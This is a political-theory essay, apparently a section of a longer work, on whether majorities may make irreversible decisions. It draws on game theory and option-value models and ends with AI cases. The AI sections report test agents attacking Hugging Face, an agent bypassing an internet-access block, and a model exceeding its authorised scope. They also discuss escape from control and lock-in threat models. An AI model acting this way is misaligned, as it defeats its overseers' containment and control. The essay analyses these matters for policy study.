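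Vobruba found European practice "almost absurd" because it treated votes against further integration as provisional and votes in favour as final. Irish voters, for example, rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and approved it in a second vote in 2002, and no third vote followed. Like the defenders of the lake, the treaty's opponents had to win every time. Vobruba argued that decisions of such historical importance in particular ought to be reversible. He wanted qualified majorities for basic questions of integration, and he welcomed the exit clause in the draft European constitution. The Treaty of Lisbon later included an exit clause, which the United Kingdom used.

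A minority that lives together in one region can imagine governing itself. Vobruba expects such a minority to be least likely to accept a majority decision when it also regards its interests as especially important or the decision as irreversible. Weak regions give in, but a rich region or member state that pays more into the common budget than it receives can threaten to leave. The others therefore avoid outvoting it, which annoys the weaker members.

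All this concerns what minorities will accept, while Offe's claim is about what binds them. These can differ, since a weak minority may comply with a permanent decision it has good reason to reject, and a powerful one may defy a decision it could easily have reversed at the next vote.

### Are reversible decisions better decisions?

Andrae focuses on the quality of the decision rather than the losers' reaction. He argues, first, that political decisions tend to be more rational when their consequences have to be reversible. By rational he means that a decision reaches its goals efficiently and that the people making it argue well, which includes knowing that they may be wrong. Second, he argues that majority decisions are of higher democratic quality when their consequences are reversible.

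Support for the first thesis comes from Dewey and his fellow pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who took scientific inquiry as a model. If a community learns by trying things and correcting its errors, it should avoid experiments it cannot stop. This is plausible as a tendency, but finality has advantages too. People may deliberate more carefully when they know they will not get another chance, and some policies work only if everyone believes they will last. When the president of the European Central Bank said in 2012 that the euro was irreversible, he was trying to reassure investors who feared a country might leave. Andrae takes such statements more literally, as announcements that every later generation will have fewer options.

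The second thesis goes further than the ordinary case for revisable laws because it also requires that a later majority be able to change those laws' results.

German nuclear policy shows that a law can be reversible even when its effects are not. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In 2010 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives, and in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the same coalition shortened them again. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. By Przeworski's standard this is democracy working well, since each side won power and used it to change the policy. But all any of these majorities could do about the existing waste was look for somewhere to store it.

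Andrae gives two reasons why governments keep making decisions that are irreversible in practice. First, politicians want to leave a legacy. A palace is fairly harmless because a later government can pull it down, but a reform that reaches into many parts of society at once is more serious, as with the 1976 law on employee representation in German companies. Second, the parts of modern societies increasingly depend on one another, so undoing one policy disturbs many others. If he is right, such decisions will become more common even if no government aims to make them irreversible.

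### Four questions to ask of any decision

Opponents of almost any policy can call it irreversible. Four questions help to check the claim.

1. Can a later majority repeal the rule?
2. Can anyone undo the effects?
3. At what cost?
4. Would the people able to undo them still want to?

| Decision | Repeal the rule? | Undo the effects? | Cost of undoing them | Would people want to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
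| Using nuclear power | Yes, as Germany did | The waste remains | No payment would be enough | Probably, as far as the waste is concerned |
| Stationing missiles in 1983 | Yes | Yes, unless war broke out first | An agreement with the Soviet Union | Yes, by 1987 |
| Adopting the euro | Only by a difficult exit | Mostly | Probably a banking crisis and disputes over debts | Some voters would |
| Abolishing slavery | In many countries, by the usual procedure | In principle, by force | A terrible wrong to the people enslaved | No |

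The first two questions separate revisable rules from reversible effects, and the third separates strict from practical irreversibility. The fourth is needed because a decision traps people only if someone wants to undo it. Andrae's standard for a prohibitive cost includes the same condition.

The fourth answer can mislead, because a decision can change who the voters are and what they want. If a majority expels its opponents, a later poll may find nobody who wants to reverse the expulsion. The settlement policy that Andrae mentions creates voters who would lose their homes if it were reversed. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Vobruba thinks opponents of European integration may come to accept it if it succeeds and they share in the success. So it matters whether former losers were persuaded by the results or are no longer among the voters.

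A majority's authority is weakest when the answers to the second and third questions show that nobody will be able to undo the effects without unbearable loss, and the answer to the fourth shows that later citizens would want to. Nuclear waste fits this description, but the missiles of 1983 fit it only in the risk of war. The test does not measure exactly how much authority is lost. It also depends on predictions, and both sides in a dispute will be tempted to answer the questions in their own favour.

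### Every decision leaves something behind

Critics can reply that the second question rules out every decision. If parliament votes against building a hospital, the next parliament can build it but cannot bring back a patient who died in the meantime. Money spent on a motorway cannot go to schools that year, and later funding comes too late for children who have since grown up. Andrae calls war the extreme case, because nobody can restore the lives lost. Yet few people think that a parliament has no authority over hospitals, roads or national defence.

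The jurist Hasso Hofmann, whom Andrae quotes, gives the best answer when he writes that revisability can reasonably mean only that people keep the chance to change course and decide the matter again. The hospital meets this test because every later patient can benefit from a change of policy. Draining the lake fails it because the lake will no longer exist when people reconsider. Andrae likewise requires only that people can restore something about as useful as what they lost, which most public works can satisfy.

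War is a harder case. A country that goes to war can usually make peace later, so the decision to fight meets Hofmann's condition. But a conscript who opposed the war and died in it gains nothing from the next election. Hofmann's condition protects only the choices of later majorities, but the deaths of people who could have joined one have to count too.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that a majority has no legitimate authority over anything irreversible, because a majority would then have almost no authority. But its authority could still weaken by degrees, as a decision removes more later choices and permanently takes more from particular people.

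### Doing nothing can be permanent too

The missile debate resembled the case of the endangered species in the previous section. Supporters of deployment feared that if West Germany refused, the Soviet Union would gain lasting power to intimidate it. If they were right, refusal could also have closed off choices that later voters would have wanted, so both sides could claim to be defending the freedom of later majorities.

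Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, suggests that inaction is now the more common danger. He argues that in the twentieth century the majority's short-term interest in a welfare state largely matched the long-term good of society. On public debt, education and the climate, the majority now often benefits from leaving things as they are, at the expense of minorities and future generations. He asks whether an American majority's decision not to reduce emissions is still democratic if Pacific islanders lose their homes forever as a result. The islanders had no vote in that decision, so the example raises a problem about borders as well as permanent loss. Zürn presents this as a hypothesis about why people have lost trust in parliaments, and he admits that his survey data do not prove it.

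His example counts against the obvious remedy of requiring larger majorities for irreversible decisions. Suppose a parliament of 100 members needs 67 votes to pass a law on emissions, because the law would transform the economy in ways that are hard to undo. If 60 members are in favour, the other 40 can block it. The climate then changes permanently because a minority blocked the law, even though nobody voted for that outcome.

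Defenders of Offe can answer that he gave no general preference to the status quo. The four questions apply to rejecting a proposal as well as to adopting it. If both options are permanent and comparably serious, irreversibility is no reason to prefer either, and the majority can decide as usual. The objection still applies to any rule that treats inaction as automatically safe.

### Who decides instead?

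If the majority may not settle a question, someone else will. Had the blockades of 1983 stopped the deployment, a few thousand people would have overruled a parliament elected that same year. A 1987 essay in the German periodical APuZ raises the possibility that majorities might bring a country closer to war or speed up the destruction of the environment. It then separates the question of who should have the legal right to make the final decision from the question of whether it is wise to use that right. Someone may believe that the majority should have the last word and still advise it to hold back and consider the minority's wishes.

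This distinction weakens much of the objection, since restraint can address many of Offe's concerns. But the losers must still rely on the winners' good sense, and the dispute began because they did not trust it.

Bobbio (1981) points out in *Die Mehrheitsregel* that democracies do not make all their collective decisions by majority rule, and that other regimes use it too. Aristotle had already observed that oligarchies and aristocracies decide by majority among their own members. Courts, constitutional rights and negotiated agreements limit majorities in every modern democracy.

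Another reply is that a minority's veto does less lasting damage than a majority's irreversible act. If 45 townspeople stop the other 55 from draining the lake this year, the 55 can try again next year, whereas the 45 would have no second chance once the lake was drained. But this holds only while the veto is temporary. A minority that can block the project every year can keep the majority losing for as long as it likes. A fixed delay avoids this. Sweden's parliament, for example, amends the constitution by voting twice with a general election in between, and a simple majority is enough in the second vote.

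Germany's constitutional court took a different approach in March 2021, when it ruled on young people's challenge to the country's climate law, which set targets only up to 2030. The judges held that the law allowed such high emissions before then that drastic restrictions on freedom might be unavoidable afterwards. They ordered parliament to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, and it passed stricter targets that summer. A small group of unelected judges had limited the majority, as the objection predicts, but a majority in parliament still chose the policy.

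So the objection holds against permanent vetoes and private groups that enforce their own verdicts, but it is much weaker against delays or courts that send laws back to parliament.

### Permanent for good reason

Some changes should be permanent. Hardly anyone regrets that abolition was permanent or thinks that former slaveholders deserved a fair chance to bring slavery back. Yet under Andrae's second thesis, reversibility makes a majority decision more democratic, so abolition seems to count as a defective decision.

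Part of the answer is that abolition is less irreversible than it looks. The Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in the United States in 1865, can be repealed like any other amendment. It lasts because nobody able to repeal it wants to, which is the subject of the fourth question, and people who still support a rule are not locked in by it.

Slavery had kept millions of people from voting or deciding much else about their own lives. Abolition took one option away from slaveholders and opened many to the people they had enslaved. The reason to keep decisions reversible is to let equals take turns deciding, so it cannot require them to keep open the option of ending that equality. The same reasoning supports permanent protection for the right to vote and for free elections, because later majorities could not form without them.

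However, people who make a rule permanent always think they have a good reason. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Civil War made it irrelevant. Slavery was also legal in North Carolina when its 1776 constitution, which Andrae cites, said that the state's declaration of rights ought never to be violated "on any pretense whatsoever".

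The objection therefore holds against Andrae's second thesis if the thesis is meant to cover every decision. Permanence is easiest to defend when it protects the conditions that allow people to take turns. Most disputed decisions, such as those on reactors, railways and currencies, don't protect those conditions, so their supporters need a different defence.

### Losers who never had a vote

People not yet born are on the losing side of many permanent decisions, and they are in a worse position than any outvoted minority. Opponents of nuclear power could campaign, vote and protest, but someone born in the year 3000 will have had no chance to oppose the production of waste in the 1980s. In Przeworski's game, the winners leave the losers a share because the losers might otherwise fight. People who do not exist yet cannot fight, so an arrangement can leave them nothing and still be self-enforcing.

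Andrae, drawing on a 2013 chapter by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, notes that present decisions have lasting effects on the surroundings of generations who took no part in them. He proposes imagining a vote that includes all living and future generations. This soon fails as a way of counting votes. Nuclear waste that lasts ten thousand years will affect more than 300 generations. If each had equal weight, the generation that used the electricity would have less than one third of one percent of the votes, and would lose whenever the others agreed. No one knows how the others would vote, either. Some might think that the wealth and knowledge they inherited were worth the trouble of guarding the waste.

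The imaginary vote is more useful as a reminder that a large majority today may be a small minority of everyone concerned. It is also a reason to be careful about unanimity. If all 100 living voters agree to bury waste where nobody can recover it, none of them has lost the vote, but the decision may still harm many people born later.

Philosophers have a further doubt about whether such people can complain. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. Without nuclear power, the particular people who live beside the waste might never have existed, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. But the democratic complaint does not depend on their being worse off. It is that earlier voters have already made a choice for whoever is alive then.

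Legal and physical permanence also affect future people differently. A determined majority might remove even an entrenched clause by replacing the whole constitution, but changing the law would not get rid of radioactive waste. Any assessment of what the living may decide for the unborn should therefore consider effects as well as rules.

The unborn depend in practice on the goodwill of the living. In a 1989 essay that Andrae quotes, Offe thought this goodwill was limited because we will not live to meet anyone beyond our great-grandchildren, and later generations cannot punish or reproach us. Andrae hopes that belonging to a nation can extend this goodwill, since a nation connects the living with the dead and the unborn. That may help with public debt or old forests, but it is little use for waste that will probably outlast every existing state.

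Since 1994, Article 20a of the German constitution has recognised a responsibility towards future generations. In the 2021 climate case, the court held that this gives the state a duty, but that people who do not yet exist have no rights of their own to enforce it. The judges could act because the plaintiffs were alive and young enough to expect the restrictions in their own lifetimes. If harm begins only after everyone now living has died, no such plaintiff will exist until it is too late to prevent the harm.

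## How permanent can a decision be before waiting stops paying?

Unlike people not yet born, today's losers can fight over a permanent decision. Przeworski used a coin-toss game to explain their patience, and the same game can show how much permanence they would tolerate.

In the worked example, the winner of each round takes 0.7 of the pie, a fight is worth 4 to each side, and a loser with an even chance of winning each later round values waiting at 4.8. This assumes the whole pie is at stake again in the next election. If the first winner instead keeps a share s of the pie permanently, later elections decide only the remaining 1 − s, and the value of waiting falls proportionally, to 4.8(1 − s).

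A loser that fights before the share is gone can win the whole pie, so fighting is still worth 4. Fighting becomes better than waiting once s exceeds one sixth.

That threshold is only an illustration, because it depends on the assumed numbers. If a fight cost each side 2 instead of 1, the loser would tolerate a permanent loss of 37.5 percent. If both sides cared more about the future, with a discount factor of 0.95, the limit would fall to about 8 percent, because the fight would still cost 1 while the prize would be worth twice as much.

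### Good odds on a smaller prize

A better chance of winning later makes the loser more tolerant, but only up to a point.

| Loser's chance in each later election (p) | Value of waiting if nothing is permanent | Largest permanent share it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.08 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 5.52 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 6.24 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 6.60 | 39% |

A party that is certain to win every later election will still fight if the first winner is about to take half the pie permanently, because waiting is then worth only 3.3. Honest elections on a fixed date can't reassure it, because too little of the pie is still at stake in them.

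The winner has a reason to hold back, as in the original game. If it permanently takes exactly one sixth of what is in dispute, it can expect 6 in total, compared with 4 from a fight. A winner that knows the limit will therefore stop there, provided that what is in dispute can be divided that way.

### Why permanence brings conflict forward

Suppose the winner is about to take a fifth of the pie. Waiting is worth 3.84 to the loser and fighting is worth 4, so the loser fights. Once the fifth is gone, even a successful rebellion can win only the remaining four fifths. Fighting is then worth 3, and the loser does better to stay quiet. Resistance therefore makes sense for the loser only before the decision takes effect.

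This applies to effects that nobody can undo. If the winner has only written its share into an unamendable clause, the loser has no reason to hurry, because a victorious rebel can discard the clause. Calm after an irreversible decision is also poor evidence of losers' consent, since the same people might have fought a month earlier.

Conflict can even start before the vote. If the vote permanently decides who gets half the pie, the winner can expect 7.6 and the loser 2.4. A party with a one-in-four chance of winning can therefore expect 3.7 if it accepts the result. It would rather fight, so it has a reason to prevent the vote.

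Fighting is still wasteful. It leaves the two sides with 8 between them instead of 10, so some bargain would be better for both. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes two explanations political scientists give for such waste. The sides may have private information, for example about their own strength, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

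A permanent share creates a commitment problem. The winner could promise to compensate the loser in later years, but once the share is gone, the loser can no longer credibly threaten to fight and the winner has no selfish reason to pay. The winner therefore has to compensate the loser up front. In the example, it can pay enough out of the current round's pie only if the permanent share is no more than a third. If the share is larger, the winner would have to borrow or find someone both sides trust to enforce its promise.

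The same reasoning explains some wars. A state may attack a rival that is growing stronger, because the rival cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength later.

### What waiting is worth when nobody threatens to fight

The winners may also want to postpone a permanent decision for their own sake, because they could be making a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem in the development of wild land. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, but people may learn later how much they value it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance of learning more gives preservation extra value, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

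For example, a project may turn out to be worth +12 or −8 to a society, with equal probability.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, for good | 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 | 2 |
| Wait a year, learn, then decide | 0.9 × (0.5 × 12) | 5.4 |
| Act now, with a right to undo it at a cost of 1 | 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 1 | 5.5 |

The society that waits goes ahead only if the news is good. A year's delay reduces the project's value by a tenth, hence the 0.9, but the society avoids the loss of 8. Waiting is worth 3.4 more than acting at once, and that difference is the option value.

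Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that economists use "option value" for two slightly different quantities. The figure of 3.4 is the difference between waiting, worth 5.4, and acting now, worth 2. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" isolates the gain from learning. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If a society waited a year and learned nothing, the project would be worth 1.8, so learning accounts for 3.6 of the 5.4. Without learning, waiting would be worth 0.2 less than acting now.

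The last row of the table assumes that the project does no harm before the society undoes it, and gives the cost of undoing it in today's money. Acting now is then slightly better than waiting, because a good project starts a year earlier. This advantage disappears if undoing the project costs more than 1.2, or if a bad project does even a little damage in the meantime. So a right to reverse a decision can replace delay only when reversal is cheap and people notice the mistake in time.

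Option value protects against mistakes, so it offers less to people who already know they will lose. If the majority would certainly gain 12 from the project and the minority would certainly lose 8, another year of study would change nothing.

Alternation in power makes losers patient, but it can also make a majority unwilling to wait, because the majority could lose office first. If the opposition would never adopt the project and the majority has one chance in three of still governing next year, waiting is worth only 1.8 to the majority, so it acts now and gets 2.

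### How many votes should a permanent decision need?

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a vote on whether to adopt an irreversible project this year or decide again next year. Each year, the project costs every voter the same amount, between 0 and 1, and each voter gains either 1 or nothing. Voters know whether they would gain this year, but not yet whether they would gain next year.

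If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, simple majority is the best rule on average when the first vote is final. If there is a second vote and each voter also has an even chance of gaining, the best rule requires between 7/11 and two thirds of the votes, or roughly 64 to 67 percent, and simple majority is the worst rule, behind even unanimity.

A permanent project that costs 0.8 a year in a large electorate shows why. Someone who gains this year gets 0.2 now but expects to lose 0.3 next year, for a total of −0.1. That person would vote no if rejection were final. Under simple majority, however, a rejected project has about an even chance of passing next year, so voting no has an expected value of −0.15. Voting yes has the smaller expected loss, so a majority may adopt the project even though every one of its members expects to lose by it. Under a two-thirds rule, those voters can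 safely reject the project now, because in a large electorate it would almost never pass next year.

With a cheap project, the effect is reversed. If the project costs 0.2 a year, someone who gains nothing this year loses 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 next year, for a net gain of 0.1. Under simple majority, that voter would rather wait, because waiting is worth 0.15. If next year's vote needed two thirds, the project would probably never pass, so the same voter supports it today. A higher threshold can therefore turn opponents of a good project into supporters.

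The second vote can also do harm. Messner and Polborn found that, with more than five voters, a single final vote by simple majority gives better results on average than a vote that allows waiting, even if the latter uses the best threshold. A second vote gives bad projects another chance to pass, which a final vote rules out. The defenders of the lake had the same problem when their opponents could demand a new ballot every year.

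Even when there is some chance that undoing a project will be free, the best threshold in the model stays above 7/11 and may rise towards three quarters, so simple majority does not become best again. In this version, ending a project takes as many votes as starting one, so the high threshold also protects projects already under way.

These results give only limited support to supermajorities for permanent decisions. The results depend on people not knowing how a project will affect them. Messner and Polborn say that the model fits job quotas poorly, for example, because most people know whether they will benefit. The more stable people's interests are, the closer the best rule comes to simple majority, so a persistent minority needs another argument for protection. The model also assumes that waiting does no lasting damage, which is untrue of the climate.

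### Being trapped by an experiment

Often a society can learn about a reform only by trying it. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, studied what happens when voters decide together whether to try one. In his example, a community chooses every month between central production with equal pay and a system where people choose their own tasks and keep what they earn. Some members have a talent that would make them better off under the second system, but they discover this only after the community has tried it.

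A voter who agrees to the trial faces two risks. If most members discover a talent, they will keep the new system forever, leaving the untalented stuck with it. Strulovici calls this the "loser trap". If too few discover one, the rest may vote to go back, and those who had found their talent lose the benefit. He calls this "winner frustration". Because of these risks, a group that decides by majority experiments less than any member would if deciding alone.

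The effect can be large. Suppose the old system pays everyone 1 a year, the new one pays 3 to people it suits and nothing to the others, and a trial would reveal almost immediately whom it suits. One person living alone would always try it, since they would lose almost nothing by switching back. According to Strulovici's formula, a community of 101 would refuse the trial unless each member had nearly a one-in-three chance of being suited to the new system. A planner who wanted the highest total income would always run the trial.

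In this model, good news for one person makes the others more willing to continue the reform, although they have learned nothing about whether it suits them. Each new winner makes the group less likely to abandon the reform just as another person discovers that it suits them. The effect stops with the winner who completes a majority, because the others can then no longer reverse the reform.

In the loser trap, unlike the case of draining a lake, the community could still return to central production, but no majority wants to. The losers have become a persistent minority, and a right to reopen the question won't help them unless they can persuade some of the winners.

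Changing to another fixed threshold does not solve the problem. If keeping the reform requires unanimity, nobody can be trapped in it, but winners can hardly expect to enjoy it for long. Strulovici's solution is a threshold that rises on a schedule agreed at the start. The community can begin the trial with few votes but needs more and more to continue it, because a good reform should produce more winners as time passes.

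Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simpler version of the problem in the laboratory. They compared majority voting with the theoretically best rule for that version, a rule that allowed no votes partway through the experiment. Surprisingly, simple majority did better. Real groups may be less afraid of being trapped than the voters in the theory, or may handle a complicated choice differently. The result is a reason not to design voting rules from the mathematics alone.

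Whether delay is wise thus depends on whether voters can learn without acting. In Messner and Polborn's model, voters learn while they wait, as voters outside the euro can by watching the countries that use it. In Strulovici's model, voters learn nothing until they act, so a small trial that they can actually end is worth more to them than a postponement.

### Binding the next government on purpose

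The first winner in the extended game takes its permanent share because it wants that share. A government may also commit resources because its opponents are about to take over. Persson and Svensson's (1989) *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* describes a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want more. If it cuts taxes and borrows, the next government will have to spend part of its revenue on the debt, leaving less for public services. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen if each had ruled throughout.

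Borrowing also has a drawback for the conservatives, because taxes are too low now and will have to be too high later. Expecting to lose office makes them borrow more only if they are "stubborn", meaning that they care more about the level of spending than about the damage done by uneven taxes. A left-wing government that expects to lose has the opposite incentive, to raise taxes and pay off debt so that its successor has money to spend.

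Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested this on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. He estimated that a right-wing government certain of defeat would leave 15 percent more debt than one certain of staying in office, while a left-wing government certain of defeat would leave 11 percent less. This pattern fits Persson and Svensson's model better than Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's rival model, in which both sides borrow more when they expect to lose.

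Nobody recorded what those governments expected, so Pettersson Lidbom inferred it from election results and from how often power changed hands in each municipality. He adjusted for income, population and inherited debt, but municipalities where power changes hands often may differ in other ways that affect borrowing. Four earlier studies of American states or rich countries had found no systematic evidence of the practice.

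Debt is a mild way to bind a successor, because a later government can repay it. But winners who expect to lose office have the same motive to make decisions that are much harder to undo.

### When the losers can't agree on the numbers

Describing the winner's gain as a share s assumes that the winner can take part of what is at stake and leave the rest unchanged. A majority can do this with a budget but not with a lake, since draining a sixth of the water affects the rest. If the smallest possible permanent decision is worth a third of everything at stake to the losers, a winner who would be content with a sixth has to give up the project or risk a fight.

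Drawing lots would divide the chance of getting their way between the two sides, but the loser would face the same permanent loss and have the same reason to fight before it took effect. Also, no one can assign a share to something its owners would not trade for any number of future budgets, such as a burial ground.

Members of the losing party may also disagree about its chances in later elections. Suppose some put the chance of winning at 40 percent and others at 50 percent. With nothing permanent at stake, both groups agree that they should wait, because waiting pays when the chance is above 28 percent. A permanent share of 15 percent raises that threshold to about 47 percent, so the first group now wants to fight while the second still wants to wait.

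The two sides may also disagree about their chances in a fight. If the losers think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, they value a fight at 5 and will fight even when nothing is permanent. The winners may be just as confident, and neither side can easily prove the other wrong without fighting.

The two sides may disagree about the size of s. A government may believe that it is taking a tenth of what matters and that a later majority could recover most of that tenth, while its opponents believe that a third will be lost permanently.

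## Which decisions about AI could be permanent, and who gets a vote on them?

Disputes about artificial intelligence are often about how much would be lost for good. One side expects later voters to be able to correct any mistake, and the other expects them to have lost the means by then. Who is right depends on the decision. The table classifies AI decisions using the same four questions applied earlier to reactors and missiles: whether a later majority can repeal the rule, whether anyone can undo its effects, what that would take, and whether people would still want to.

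| Decision | Repeal the rule? | Undo the effects, and at what cost? | Would people want to? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes | No, copies remain in private hands | Some would, after serious misuse | Strictly irreversible, though models go out of date |
| Letting public institutions depend on AI | Yes | Yes, by rebuilding staff and skills | Only if services got worse | Reversible at first, perhaps practically irreversible later |
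| Building systems that people cannot correct or switch off | Only on paper | No, if the systems can resist | Almost certainly | Strictly irreversible, if it happens |
| Using AI to fix one group's power or values | No | No, while the arrangement works | The losers would, their descendants perhaps not | Strictly irreversible, if it is feasible |
| Granting AI systems legal standing | Yes, unless they gain votes | Mostly, but perhaps by wronging them | Disputed | Revisable, perhaps practically irreversible later |

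### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 governments, says that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them. Release also makes safeguards easier to remove and lets users run the model where nobody monitors it. A parliament could criminalize hosting the files, but it could not find every copy.

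The dispute is over how much harm follows. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should count only the harm beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine, and that the evidence for such extra harm was thin. They were writing about much weaker models than today's. But the danger may also fade even though the copies are permanent. A model that helps people break into computer systems this year may be harmless in five years, once defenders have better tools. If someone used a model to make a new disease, the effects would last much longer.

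A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them next year, so waiting has option value, as it does when deciding whether to develop wild land. But one developer's waiting achieves little if others publish. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models and each has an independent 5 percent chance of publishing in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. That company would decide for the other nine and for everyone else, even if the nine would have outvoted it.

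### Institutions that forget how to manage without AI

A benefits office that lets an AI system assess claims can return to human caseworkers a month later if they still work there. If a tenth of the people who know the old procedure leave each year and are not replaced, fewer than half remain after seven years. The decision can therefore gradually become practically irreversible even though no further vote is held, and its opponents cannot identify when they lost the chance to reverse it.

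There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in four Polish clinics (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and the doctors could presumably relearn what they had lost. The idea that a whole ministry could lose its skills permanently remains conjecture.

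Governments have abandoned automated systems before. Australia's Robodebt, a crude automated scheme, used wrong estimates of people's income to reclaim welfare payments from them. In 2020 the government agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars, but the refunds could not undo the years of distress.

Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that institutions build into everything they do. Few people call dependence on electricity lock-in, because hardly anyone would give it up. Likewise, dependence on AI traps people only if they want to stop using it. But the essay adds that AI systems may influence the preferences that democratic regulation is supposed to follow. If so, people might answer the fourth question with "no, we like it" because of what the systems had shown them. Whether dependence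 would also make citizens lose their leverage over governments is a separate question.

### Systems that nobody can switch off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control, but were improving at some of them. It also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely escape is.

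According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. So developers can lose track of their systems for days, though nobody has shown that they could lose control permanently.

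In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep control through familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Safety Report, takes permanent loss of control much more seriously. The July attack counts somewhat against relying on the familiar means, since OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents. But it also gave the company, and everyone who read its report, a chance to learn from the mistake and do better next time.

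A system that people cannot switch off would be a side effect of the decision to build a more capable one. No one would propose it directly, so its opponents would have no motion to vote against. The first question also changes its meaning here, because a parliament could still pass a valid law ordering a shutdown, but nobody could carry it out.

### Power or values that never change

Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs disagreed, soldiers changed sides or neighbours invaded. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do everything a human worker can would remove each of these causes.

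1. People can store a detailed description of a set of values digitally, with many copies and automatic correction of errors, so the description need not change.
2. AI systems that understand the description can run institutions. They do not age, and an institution that suspects its current systems of drifting can restore an older copy and compare.
3. If such an institution held overwhelming economic and military power, neither a rebellion nor a rival could overthrow it.

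They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. In Przeworski's game, the loser would have no chance of ever winning an election or a fight.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this would be feasible, not that it will happen. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, goes further and treats lock-in during this century as a serious possibility. He responds to people who think any influence on the distant future fades by arguing that AI could weaken several causes of fading at once, for instance if rulers lived indefinitely or could choose the values of newly created minds.

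All of this is conjecture. The third step assumes that one group gets far ahead, but several powers with comparable AI might instead keep one another in check. The second assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably hold to a set of values, and the events of 2026 suggest that they can't yet. The two gravest possibilities also rest on nearly opposite assumptions, because a group can make its power permanent only if its AI keeps obeying, while people lose control of AI only if it doesn't. Evidence for one is therefore partly evidence against the other, although a system that escaped might make its own aims permanent.

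### Legal standing for AI systems

Legal standing would let an AI system own property, make contracts or go to court in its own name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, and an ordinary majority could repeal those laws or pass opposite ones. Companies already have this kind of standing, and legislatures can still restrict or dissolve them.

If AI systems could vote, whoever ran 101 copies of one system in a town of 100 human voters could win every ballot, including any ballot on taking the copies' votes away. Few advocates of legal standing for AI ask for voting rights.

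Undoing legal standing might also be wrong. If AI systems turned out to have experiences or interests, taking away their rights would resemble the return of slavery in the earlier table, which is possible in principle but terrible for its victims. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic chance such systems will exist in the near future. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has urged companies not to build systems that even seem conscious. Refusing legal standing to AI systems with experiences or interests could also be wrong, and those systems would have lost without ever having a vote.

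*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) defends some rights for AI systems on grounds close to Przeworski's. An AI system that can earn and keep property has something to lose in a conflict with people, so it may do better by cooperating. But a system that expected the next parliament to confiscate everything would have little reason to put off a conflict. If this argument is right, the rights work better the harder they are to repeal, which gives people a reason to want them to be permanent that doesn't apply to publishing weights.

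### What people reversed in 2026

OpenAI reversed several of its plans during the year. In August, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access, OpenAI extended the pause to other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

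These decisions are good evidence that competition does not make every next step unstoppable, because a leading company stopped more than once, at some commercial risk. But the company changed only its plans. GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, so shelving it did not test whether the effects of a release could be reversed. OpenAI also decided this alone and can resume without anyone else's agreement. It said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards, and neither the public nor a legislature has a part in that judgement.

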